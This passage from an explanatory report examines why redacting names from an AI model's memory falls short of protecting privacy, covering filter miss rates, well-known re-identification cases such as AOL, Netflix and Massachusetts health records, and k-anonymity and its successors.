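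The catch rate also varies by language, from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese in OpenAI's synthetic tests of 13 other languages. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions, so it may protect one person in a meeting better than another. A high catch rate in a new language can also come with many wrong deletions. The conventional detector that Garza and colleagues tested caught 92% of items in Italian, but 70% of its deletions were mistakes.

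To redact a screenshot, software must find the right area of the picture as well as recognise the text. In Beaumont's test on synthetic app screens, OCR followed by text patterns covered every sensitive area in only 2.6% of the images that contained any. None of the large models reached 5%, mostly because they placed the boxes too loosely. A small detector trained for the job reached 95.3%, but its training images came from the same generator as the test images, and Beaumont expects a lower score on real screens. A specialised detector also did better on *WebPII*, a benchmark of 44,865 synthetic shopping pages presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The benchmark's own trained model scored 0.753 out of 1 on a standard measure of how accurately objects are located, against 0.357 for a method based on extracting the text.

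### Five hundred items at 99%

Even an excellent filter leaves something behind when it has to work for weeks. Suppose it catches 99% of sensitive items and Dana's memory contains 500 of them. On average it misses 500 × 0.01 = 5. The chance that it catches one item is 0.99, so the chance that it catches all 500 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.0066. That leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one miss:

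1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

| Catch rate | Average misses in 500 items | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

If the filter catches 99% of items, a miss becomes more likely than not at 69 items. Computer History produces 48 summaries in an eight-hour day, so with just one name in each, Dana would pass 500 items in eleven working days.

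The last column assumes that each item is equally likely to be missed, independently of the others. In practice, misses cluster. In the résumé test, the pattern filter missed the same kind of item 100 times out of 100, and a filter that doesn't know a company's format for access keys will probably miss every such key. Clustering leaves the average at five misses but can greatly lower the chance of having any. In the extreme case, a filter would have a 99% chance of catching everything and a 1% chance of missing all 500 items. Most users would then have no misses instead of the few that are nearly certain without clustering, but an unlucky minority would have every item missed.

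The more often a password appears on screen, the more likely the filter is to miss a copy. If it appears on 30 screens, the filter has to remove all 30 copies, because a thief needs only one. The filter's results on those copies are not independent, but the words around the password vary, and Piltch's tests show that whether the filter catches it can depend heavily on those words.

### Passwords, keys and card numbers

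Misses do the most harm when they expose secrets. One missed password can let a thief empty an account, whereas five missed mentions of a colleague's surname may do no harm. Redaction also works best on secrets, provided that the issuer sets a fixed format. For example, card numbers have a checksum, and many access keys start with a recognisable prefix. OpenAI's filter caught every account number that had a label before it, and 96.5% of the secret tokens in a collection of program code.

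Deleting a secret such as Dana's card number also removes the whole harm, because nothing else in her entry would help anyone reconstruct it, whereas a reader may still work out her name from the rest. Each deletion helps by itself, so a filter that removes 480 of 500 access keys protects those 480 from a thief, even though the other 20 still need protecting. If Dana discovers that the filter missed a key, she can cancel it, which she can't do with a diagnosis.

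An assistant usually doesn't need to remember secrets such as card numbers. It can remember that Dana paid by card and leave the number to a password manager or the bank. So it's reasonable to delete secrets before storage, which is early enough to protect them if the laptop is stolen. Screenpipe's *Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes an optional step that uses 27 text patterns to remove secrets before the text enters the database. But by then the recorder has already written the screenshot to disk.

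The filter is weakest at catching passwords that people invent. "Harpstring7" has no checksum or prefix, and without a label it looks like a username or a file name. Excluding password managers from capture helps, but not when someone pastes a password into a chat.

### What the agent loses

Deleting too much also makes the assistant less useful, because it can only work with what is left. OpenAI published its filter with a demonstration on an email about a product launch. The filter masks the launch date and the project file number, so an assistant with only the redacted version could not tell its user when the launch is or which file to open. It also replaces both the sender and the recipient with [PRIVATE_PERSON], so the assistant cannot tell from the placeholders who wrote to whom.

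Numbered placeholders are meant to solve this, but they work only if the software recognises that two names belong to one person. In an example from Yashwant and colleagues, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1], "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2] and the person he lists as a reference becomes [PERSON_3], so a résumé that names two people appears to name three. A language model might then conclude that someone other than Kowalczyk prefers the first shift. The team had not yet tested whether placeholders change the quality of a model's answers. In a memory that covers months, each person would also have to keep the same number across entries, or [PERSON_1] could refer to the headteacher in one entry and a plumber in another.

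Filters that use language models to rewrite text can even add people who were not in the original. Garza and colleagues describe a model that turned "Thank you for your interest" into a sentence addressed to a masked name. An assistant reading the result could not tell that this person never existed.

OpenAI's filter has settings that let developers favour either a higher catch rate or higher precision. For secrets, it makes sense to favour the catch rate, because masking a few harmless strings usually does less damage than exposing a working key. The 96.5% catch rate on program code came with 75% precision, so a quarter of what the filter masked was not a secret. The choice is harder for names and dates, because the assistant needs them to answer ordinary questions about who someone met and when.

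## What happened when datasets were released with the names removed?

A filter that caught everything on its list would still leave the rest of the text. Several organisations have released personal records in roughly that state, with the names removed and most of the rest intact, and outsiders have then identified some of the people in them.

### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL put 20 million search queries online for academic researchers. About 657,000 people had made the queries over three months. AOL replaced each user name with a number but left the queries unchanged. Of the well-known releases, this one most resembles an assistant's memory, because it recorded what people wanted to know, in their own words and in order.

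In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe how they traced an AOL user who had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", for homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Those searches were enough to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who recognised them when a reporter read some of them to her. She is the only user the article names, although several bloggers claimed to have identified others. AOL had already apologised and taken the file down, but copies kept circulating. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, AOL's chief technology officer left and the company fired two other employees.

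No single query identified Arnold. Many people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn or for somebody called Arnold, but the user number showed that one person had done both. Numbered placeholders and per-user codes link entries in a redacted memory in the same way.

The AOL case is weaker evidence against pattern-based redaction than it may seem, because AOL never filtered the queries, some of which contained social security numbers. A modern filter would have caught most of those numbers, and probably most mentions of the surname Arnold. But filters miss more names in short, unlabelled text like search queries, so one of the several mentions could easily have slipped through.

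Even if the filter had caught every name and the town, the log would still have included "60 single men", "numb fingers" and "dog that urinates on everything", among hundreds of other searches. A reporter in New York probably could not have identified the woman from these, but a friend who knew she was a widow with three dogs might have recognised her.

Someone who identified a searcher could also draw the wrong conclusions about her. Arnold had searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", and a reader could easily have decided that she was ill. She told the reporters that she looked up medical conditions for worried friends.

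### Matching people by their films

Film ratings contain almost nothing that a text filter would remove. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films and published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants. It removed their personal details and kept each rating, from one to five stars, with its date. Netflix said even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had published only a sample and had altered some of the data.

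Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how little an attacker needs to know. Suppose someone has learned over lunch which films a colleague liked and roughly when she rated them. Their program compares these facts with every record and gives each record a score:

score = sum over the known films of weight × (rating closeness + date closeness)

- The weight is 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so rare films count for more.
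- Rating closeness is e^(−s/1.5), where s is the difference in stars.
- Date closeness is e^(−d/30), where d is the difference in days.

Both kinds of closeness equal 1 for an exact match and fall towards 0 as the difference grows, so a slightly wrong fact lowers them only a little.

Suppose the colleague gave four stars to an obscure documentary that 100 subscribers rated, and five stars to a blockbuster that 100,000 rated. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 1/2 and 1/5. Record A has four stars for the documentary, three days off the expected date, and no rating for the blockbuster, so it scores 0.5 × (1 + 0.905) = 0.95. Record B matches the blockbuster's rating and date exactly but has no rating for the documentary, so it scores 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 0.40. Record A scores higher because fewer subscribers rated the documentary, which gives it more weight.

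Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the colleague might not be there. The program therefore reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. To test this rule, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the program on a subscriber's record, then deleted the record and ran the program again. In most cases the program found the record the first time and correctly reported it missing the second time.

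| What the attacker knows | Records the attacker can single out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

Knowing only two of a subscriber's ratings and their dates still reduced the uncertainty to an average of about 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records. The requirement that the films be obscure is also easy to meet, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

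These percentages show how many records an attacker could single out, but Narayanan and Shmatikov put names to only a handful. They found two of the acquaintances who had given them their rating histories. Netflix had altered at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other. They also compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb with the Netflix records. Two users matched strongly, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations between the best and second-best candidates, compared with no more than about 2 for nearly all the others. Nobody confirmed these two matches with the users, but they are very unlikely to be coincidences.

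One of those users had rated political documentaries and religious films on Netflix but not on IMDb, and the researchers inferred his politics and guessed at his religion from those ratings. They also wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, implied something about his weight, which is a much weaker inference.

Adding more people to a dataset gives little protection against this kind of attack. If each wrong record agrees with the target on fewer than half of the target's items, the chance that it agrees on m randomly chosen items is below 0.5^m, and the chance of any false match among N records is below N × 0.5^m. To push that bound below 1%, an attacker needs 26 facts with 480,000 records and 36 with 480 million, so a provider that pooled a thousand times as many users would make the attacker learn only ten more facts. The Netflix experiments needed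 far fewer facts than this worst-case formula suggests.

The harp lesson in Dana's memory could identify her just as an obscure documentary could identify a Netflix subscriber. Narayanan and Shmatikov rejected the idea that a publisher can list the identifying fields in advance, because any fact becomes an identifier once someone looking for the person knows it. A pattern-based filter depends on such a list. The Netflix data was easier to compare than a memory, though, because every film had one title throughout, whereas a memory might mention "harp" in one entry and "her music thing" in another. A person or program first has to turn the text into facts that can be compared.

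### Medical records

The most famous re-identification took place in Massachusetts in the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission, a state agency, had shared insurance claims covering 135,000 patients. It removed their names and addresses but left in their sex, full date of birth and five-digit postal code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20, matched it to the claims on those three fields and identified one person, the governor, William Weld. The case led her to propose k-anonymity, which requires every row of a table to match at least k−1 others on its indirect identifiers.

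The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that Weld was an unusual target. The voter list left out everyone who had not registered to vote, so a man who was unique on the list might have shared his birth date, sex and postal code with a neighbour who wasn't on it. Newspapers had also reported Weld's collapse at a public event, so Sweeney could check the match in a way that would not have been possible for most patients. Similar uncertainty gives Dana some protection against strangers, since a stranger who finds a physics teacher with a harp-playing daughter may still have the wrong teacher. But her neighbour can check the match against what he already knows about her.

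In August 2016, the Australian Department of Health published 30 years of medical and prescription bills for 10% of the population, about 2.9 million people. It encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks. It kept each patient's year of birth, sex and state, and a code for each treatment or prescription. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers, and the department took the data offline. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) then showed that an attacker could identify patients without decrypting anything.

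The researchers searched Wikipedia and news stories for mothers whose children's birthdays were known, footballers with known injuries, and politicians whose operations had been reported. They wrote 43 queries from these details, and seven returned exactly one record. They estimated that three or four of those seven records belonged to the right person.

Blurring the dates protected privacy less than the department had hoped. Even allowing for the two-week shifts, more than 55,000 mothers in the data had a unique combination of their own birth year and their children's birth dates. Shifts of up to four weeks would still have left 30,000 mothers unique, and shifts of up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000. Rounding the times in an assistant's memory would have the same problem, and would also make the assistant worse at answering questions about when something happened.

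The health minister at the time reportedly said that no patient information had been compromised, and the privacy regulator found that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019). The government also tried and failed to criminalize re-identifying people in published government data. Culnane and colleagues objected that such a law would discourage the researchers who find these weaknesses, while a health insurer could secretly match the records to its own customers.

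The latest large failure involved UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. It removes names, addresses, exact birth dates and health service numbers before sharing data with approved scientists. Some of those scientists accidentally uploaded parts of the data with their code to GitHub, a public code-sharing website. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants. In March 2026 the Guardian, with one volunteer's cooperation, showed that it could find her in the exposed data.

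Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), told participants that the Guardian's identification of a volunteer was not a failure of Biobank's approach, because she had given the newspaper specific health information. He said Biobank had seen no evidence in 14 years of anyone "being unwillingly identified". Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, reply that the Guardian needed only two easily known facts. The volunteer's consent matters to whether the newspaper behaved properly, but the match was possible without it, since a colleague or former partner might already know the same two facts.

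A month later, somebody offered data on all 500,000 volunteers for sale on a website owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Biobank had given the data to three research institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. The technology minister, Ian Murray, said the fields could include sex, age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and laboratory measurements. He could not completely guarantee that nobody could be identified, but thought identifying someone would take a "very advanced" method, as Newswav's *Half a million Biobank members had data listed for sale, minister says* reports. Anyone who knew a participant's birth month and a few facts about their health could start with a much simpler method, looking for records that matched. By November, Biobank planned to reopen access in stages, with stricter checks on researchers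 and their institutions, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

### Unique in the data, or identified by name?

Two studies found that a few records can single out most people in anonymised data, though neither study identified anyone. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues analysed 15 months of location records for 1.5 million mobile phone users. Four places and times, accurate only to the hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2015, a second team led by de Montjoye studied card payments. Culnane and colleagues report that four transactions made 90% of people in that study unique, even without the prices, and that ten transactions still made 80% unique when the dates were blurred by 15 days.

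A unique record belongs to one person in the data, but an attacker still needs another source to learn that person's name. If the data is only a sample, a match with a named person may also be a coincidence, because the real target may have been left out. The Australian team had this problem when they looked for a senator whose tuberculosis diagnosis had been in the news. They found one man of the right age in the right state who had taken a tuberculosis test at the right time. Such tests were so rare that the match seemed reliable, but national statistics showed four tests in that age group and period, and the record turned out to be someone else's.

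The team used the same statistics to check its seven matches. One depended on an operation dated 10 May. It was the only operation of its kind that month for patients of that sex and age group in that state, but there were two in April, and the department's random date shifts could have moved either into May. The chance of a wrong match was therefore at most two in three. For two other matches the upper limits were four in five and nine in ten, though the true chances were probably much lower.

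Someone with a unique record can be identified by anyone who already holds some of the same facts alongside the person's name. A bank knows when its customers paid the doctor, and a health insurer knows what it paid out. Of the 2.1 million Australian patients with records for 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total of government medical benefits for the year. An insurer could match such totals automatically.

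An assistant's memory overlaps with many named records of this kind. The harp teacher's calendar lists Dana's daughter's lessons, the shop has the time of the purchase, and the phone company has a record of when Dana left the valley. Each of them could recognise Dana in a pooled collection from a few entries and then read the rest of her entries.

### Were these datasets properly de-identified?

Defenders of de-identification reply that most of these failures involved careless releases. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks on health and other data in which someone had re-identified real people or matched their records. On average the attackers succeeded with about 26% of the records, but many of the datasets were small, and the plausible range was 5% to 48%. In 12 of the 14 cases the publisher had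 not followed a recognised standard. AOL left its queries untouched, the Massachusetts agency kept full birth dates and postal codes, and Netflix kept the rating dates.

One of the other two attacks matched a sample of British census records with a household survey, and the researchers confirmed eight matches. The other targeted health data that met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard and correctly identified two people out of 15,000, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge de-identification either way, because nearly all the attacks had targeted poorly protected data. In a 2015 correction they disclosed that El Emam had founded a company called Privacy Analytics and that all four of them did paid consulting on de-identification. Despite this financial interest, the facts they give about each dataset are easy to check.

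Their point about AOL and Massachusetts is sound. Thelma Arnold's case doesn't show that a good filter is useless, because AOL didn't use one. Their point about Netflix is less convincing. Removing the dates would have satisfied that part of the standard, but someone who knew eight of a subscriber's less popular films could still have identified 84% of subscribers.

The larger difficulty for an assistant's memory is that Safe Harbor, the standard that did well in the test, removes facts the assistant needs. It requires every date to be cut down to the year, so an assistant could not tell Dana what she did last Tuesday or when her next harp lesson is. Screenpipe's filter and others like it remove much less, so the 0.013% figure doesn't apply to them. The figure also measures the share of patients an attacker could name by matching the whole dataset against outside records, which is different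 from Dana's risk. It doesn't measure how easily a neighbour could find one particular patient.

A second argument for removing names is that real attackers rarely try to re-identify people. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks, mostly to show that it was possible. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an American study that found no re-identification of patients, or harm to them, after leaks and hacks of more than 90 million health records between 2019 and 2021. This is somewhat reassuring about mass attacks on pooled memories. But successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet, and El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. Re-identification also takes less effort than it did in 2011, because language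 models can now do much of the matching, including on interview transcripts that Anthropic released without names.

Ford and colleagues make the best current case for sharing de-identified text. They study doctors' notes, which are closer to an assistant's memory than any table is. They estimate that the risk is close to zero by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker notices it, and that the attacker can get access to the text. The best software misses 1% to 3% of identifiers. Replacing the names it finds with invented ones makes any real name it misses hard to spot. Approved researchers can read the notes only inside a secure system, which blocks them from bringing in other data without approval.

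This calculation covers missed identifiers but not the kind of clue that would expose Dana. In the same article, Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They explain that nobody can measure this risk in free text as they would in a table, because the number of revealing facts varies between documents and is unknown until somebody reads or processes the text. Their low estimate of the risk from these clues therefore depends on the secure system.

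A provider that wants to study pooled memories could adopt the same arrangement, and the Biobank leaks are a reason to do so. Biobank had vetted its researchers and bound them by contract, but until 2024 most of them could download the data, and it could not get the copies back. Since then it has required nearly all new work to take place on its own platform. The arrangement doesn't suit the memory on Dana's laptop, because her assistant needs to combine the entries with her email, her calendar and the web to be useful.

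## Could a personal memory be made k-anonymous?

The Massachusetts insurance agency deleted its patients' names but left their exact birth dates and postcodes, which let Latanya Sweeney identify the governor's record. Her remedy was to make such details less precise until every patient matched several others on them. In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, Samarati and Sweeney proposed doing this by generalisation, which replaces a value with a broader one, and suppression, which removes it.

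*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers appears in at least k rows. If k is 3, someone who knows a person's age and postcode always finds at least three matching rows, and has at best a one-in-three chance of picking the right one. Pattern-based redaction ignores how many other people the remaining facts could describe.

### Hiding nine patients

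Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, illustrate the method with nine invented patients:

| Real postcode | Real age | Published postcode | Published age | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47677 | 29 | 476** | 20s | Heart disease |
| 47602 | 22 | 476** | 20s | Heart disease |
| 47678 | 27 | 476** | 20s | Heart disease |
| 47905 | 43 | 4790* | 40 or over | Flu |
| 47909 | 52 | 4790* | 40 or over | Heart disease |
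| 47906 | 47 | 4790* | 40 or over | Cancer |
| 47605 | 30 | 476** | 30s | Heart disease |
| 47673 | 36 | 476** | 30s | Cancer |
| 47607 | 32 | 476** | 30s | Cancer |

At first every patient is unique, so k is 1. Shortening the postcodes isn't enough, because the nine ages all differ. Rounding the ages to decades creates one group of three patients in their twenties and another of three in their thirties. But in 4790*, two patients are in their forties and one is 52. Giving all three ages as "40 or over" puts them in one group, and k reaches 3.

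Suppose Alice knows that Bob is 27, lives in 47678 and is in the table. She can't tell which of the first three rows is his, but all three patients have heart disease, so she learns his illness. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and estimate how often it would work by chance. If 60,000 rows are in groups of five and there are three equally common illnesses, all five people in a group share an illness with probability 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81. That would expose about 148 of the 12,000 groups, or 740 people. An attacker can also use background knowledge. Anyone who knows that a patient in the last group has a very low risk of heart disease can conclude that he probably has cancer.

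Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to fix this. Each group must contain at least l "well-represented" values in the sensitive column, which in the simplest version means l different illnesses. The first group has only one, so the table fails even for l = 2. In a group with three well-represented illnesses, an attacker has to rule out two of them before being sure of the third.

A group with different sensitive values can still reveal a lot about its members. Li and colleagues imagine 10,000 people tested for a virus, of whom 1% test positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is 2-diverse, but anyone known to be in it now appears to have a 50% chance of infection. In another of their examples, the illnesses in one group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, so anyone known to be in it must have a stomach problem.

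Their own proposal, t-closeness, requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to lie within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. They measure this distance by the smallest average shift in values that would turn one distribution into the other. Suppose nine people earn 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000. A group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 needs an average shift of 3,000 to match the whole table, while a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 needs only 1,333. Divided by the full range of 8,000, these distances are 0.375 and 0.167, so a limit of t = 0.2 would reject the low-paid group and accept the other.

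This protects the individuals but limits research. If illness is distributed in much the same way in every group, a researcher can learn little about how it varies with age or place, which may be what the table was published to show.

All three methods also require the publisher to decide which columns could identify people and which are sensitive. In Dana's entry, carbamazepine is both, since it is the fact she would most like to protect and it could help her pharmacist recognise her.

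### Thirty-three bits

A few facts can quickly narrow down whom a record describes, and this narrowing can be measured in bits. A fact that halves the number of people a record could describe supplies one bit, and a fact true of one person in x supplies log₂ x bits. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the world's 8.3 billion.

| What a reader knows about Dana | People left | Bits supplied |
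|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 billion | 0 |
| Which town of 900 she lives in | 900 | 23.1 |
| That she teaches physics at its only school | 1 or 2 | 8.8 to 9.8 |

If the school has two physics teachers, the daughter's harp lesson probably supplies the last bit.

Since the entry doesn't name the town, a stranger doesn't get all 23 bits at once. If 1,000 places in the world fit the description, each with one physics teacher, the stranger is about 10 bits short of identifying the teacher. If one such teacher in 500 has a daughter who learns the harp, about two candidates remain, and a search of school websites could show which one it is.

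Bits add up this way only when the facts are independent and the population is evenly spread. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook gets 29.7 bits for a US postcode, sex and full date of birth. The US population is between 2^28 and 2^29, so by that calculation everybody should be unique. But many people are not, because they live in crowded postcodes or belong to large age groups.

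### How many people are unique?

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of Americans. With town instead of ZIP code the figure was 53%, and with county 18%. A simple calculation in American Scientist (2014) also gives 87%. If each ZIP code has 5,000 people of one sex and their birth dates fall at random on 36,500 possible days, about 4,360 of them have a birth date that nobody else in the group shares.

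Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the work with published census counts and found only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. His figures are the safer ones to use, since he describes the calculation fully enough for others to repeat it. They also show how much the date matters:

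| Known along with sex | Unique within a county | Unique within a postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year only | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The typical American under 50 shared a postcode, sex and birth year with about 200 people. But people who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. Sex, county and full birth date put 43.6% of the population in groups of five or fewer.

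These studies cover whole populations. Publishers of partial datasets can still argue that a match is a coincidence, like the one with the Australian senator. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested this defence. From a sample, their model learns how common each value is and which values go together. It then estimates p, the chance that a random person fits a given record. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else fits is:

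(1 − p)^(n − 1)

If a record fits one person in 10 million, the formula gives a 37% chance that it is unique in a population of 10 million. Adding one independent fact that is true of one person in 100 lowers p to one in a billion and raises the chance of uniqueness to 99%.

When trained on only a 1% sample of US census data, Rocher and colleagues' model was wrong about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. It gave Sweeney's match of Governor Weld a 77% chance of being correct. That chance would have been 99.8% if the insurance records had shown that he had five children. The model estimated that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique given 15 demographic facts, and Rocher and colleagues extend this figure to all Americans in their headline conclusion.

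A commentary published by IAPP had already criticized the 2015 card payment study for blurring the difference between being unique in a dataset and being identified. El Emam, whose review of re-identification attacks defended careful de-identification, argued that uniqueness falls steeply as a dataset grows. By his method, 90% uniqueness in a sample could mean about 1% in the full population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* replies that his method assumes everyone in the population is either unique or has exactly one double, and that it always produces the lowest possible estimate. In the paper's own location data for 60 million people, four points singled out 93%.

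The 2019 model addresses the objection that a match may be a coincidence. The other objection still applies, because an attacker still needs the 15 facts linked to a name. Few strangers have that many facts about a Massachusetts patient, but Dana's neighbour could probably list 15 about her from memory.

El Emam was right that the size of the crowd affects how easily a person can be identified. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a formula for predicting how fast a matching method loses accuracy as the number of candidates grows. In one example, a method identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, and the formula predicts 21% among 10,000. Across 476 accuracy curves, the formula's typical error was about 5 percentage points when the crowd grew tenfold, far better than rules of thumb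 based on the average bits of identifying information per person. That average is misleading because a few people with very unusual facts can raise it while most of the crowd stays hard to tell apart. A test that identifies redacted memories among a few hundred volunteers may therefore greatly overstate the risk in a collection of a million users, unless the memories contain facts as distinctive as Dana's.

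### More columns than a crowd can cover

Sweeney's definition assumes that each row belongs to a different person. A memory has many entries per person, so five entries about Dana's physics classes could match one another and satisfy k = 5 without hiding her among other people. To apply the definition correctly, a provider would have to treat each user's whole memory as one row, with a column for every kind of fact that any user's memory might contain.

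The definition also assumes that the publisher can tell which columns an attacker might match against other sources. Sweeney thought this was usually easy, but acknowledged that a publisher can't always know what each recipient knows. In a memory, any column could serve as an indirect identifier for some attacker, as Narayanan and Shmatikov argued about film ratings.

Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated what happens when every column is open to attack. Suppose a publisher blurs each column so heavily that it only shows which half of the population a person belongs to, such as older or younger than the median. Each column still supplies one bit. With d independent columns, a given person shares a row with about N / 2^d others, where N is the population. His formula also gives the chance that a combination held by anyone is held by at least two people.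 For 6 billion people, then roughly the population of the world, the results are:

| Columns, each cut to two halves | Average number of others who match | Chance that an occupied combination has at least two people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 179 | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 5.6 | 98% |
| 33 | 0.7 | 31% |
| 35 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.3% |

Even a table of everyone alive would fail to reach k = 2 with about 35 columns that each record only whether a person is above or below the median on some measure. A memory contains far more facts than that, and most of them are much more specific.

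Facts about real people are related, which helps to hide individuals. Physics teachers, for example, tend to share some habits. Aggarwal therefore also tested 10,000 simulated records grouped into clusters of similar people. The clusters slowed the decline, but with more than 45 columns almost no record had a match. In simulated shopping data, matches disappeared quickly once an attacker could know about 15 to 20 products.

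A publisher could instead merge each person with whoever is most similar. Aggarwal measured how much detail this would lose by comparing the merged people with the two least similar people in the data. When an attacker could use 50 to 60 products to identify someone, the merged people already differed 50% to 60% as much as the least similar pair, so the merged record would describe neither person well.

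His calculation assumes an attacker who knows something about every column, and nobody knows everything about Dana. But a publisher has to protect against every reader, and each acquaintance may know different facts. With 40 facts, there are 658,008 possible sets of five.

### Two safe tables can be unsafe together

A k-anonymous table may stop protecting people when someone else publishes another table. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed in experiments that an attacker could breach privacy by combining releases that different organisations had anonymised independently.

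Suppose Bob has visited two clinics that each publish a 3-diverse table. In one table his group's illnesses are flu, asthma and cancer, and in the other they are cancer, diabetes and gastritis. Only cancer appears in both, so anyone who knows he visited both clinics learns that he has cancer.

Sweeney had already described a version of this problem with two copies of one table. One copy blurred race and postcode, and the other blurred birth year and sex. Both left the medical problem unchanged, so an attacker could use it to join the rows and recover the details that each copy had blurred. Her solution was to base every later release on the earlier ones. A provider could try this for its own users, although it would be laborious with a recorder that writes a new summary every ten minutes. It couldn't do this for data that the shop, the phone company or the harp teacher's calendar service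 might release. Ganta and colleagues point out that differential privacy provably resists such combinations, although its protection weakens as the number of releases grows.

### Singling out without a name

European law treats singling a person out as one way of identifying them. The Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU regulators, had concluded that k-anonymity removes this risk. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim reached the opposite conclusion in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019). They define an attack as successful if the attacker can use the published data to write a description that fits exactly one person in the original data, and can do so far more often than by blind guessing.

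The weakness comes from tables with many columns, where even a blurred row can be so specific that it fits only the k people in its group. Suppose the group has three people and the attacker adds the condition "born between January and April", which is true of about one person in three. The probability that exactly one of the three meets it is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)², or about 44%. In that case the attacker has singled somebody out, without learning a name or whether the attempt worked. Cohen and Nissim describe this as a possible stepping stone to greater harm. It matters more for the legal claim that k-anonymous data is anonymous than for Dana directly.

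*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) shows how to recover some of the detail that blurring removed. The attack works because good anonymisation software blurs no more than it has to. In the table of nine patients, the software would have published "40s" if all three people in 4790* had been in their forties. It published "40 or over", so at least one of them must be 50 or older. Cohen proves that every scheme of this kind is open to such attacks if it replaces values with broader categories and never blurs more than necessary. This holds even if the publisher treats every column as an indirect identifier, so choosing the columns more cautiously doesn't solve the problem.

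Cohen also tested a real release of student records from the online course provider EdX. Unlike AOL, EdX had made the records k-anonymous, and it claimed that they complied with the US law on educational privacy. Using LinkedIn profiles, Cohen re-identified only three students but showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable.

### A crowd for Dana, or for a statistic

To hide Dana's entry in a crowd, a program would have to blur it until other people's entries looked the same:

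> Autumn. Somebody bought something, asked a health question, worked, and left in the afternoon for a family commitment.

This could describe millions of people, but it would be useless to her assistant, which couldn't tell her whether grapefruit marmalade is safe with her medicine or when the next harp lesson is.

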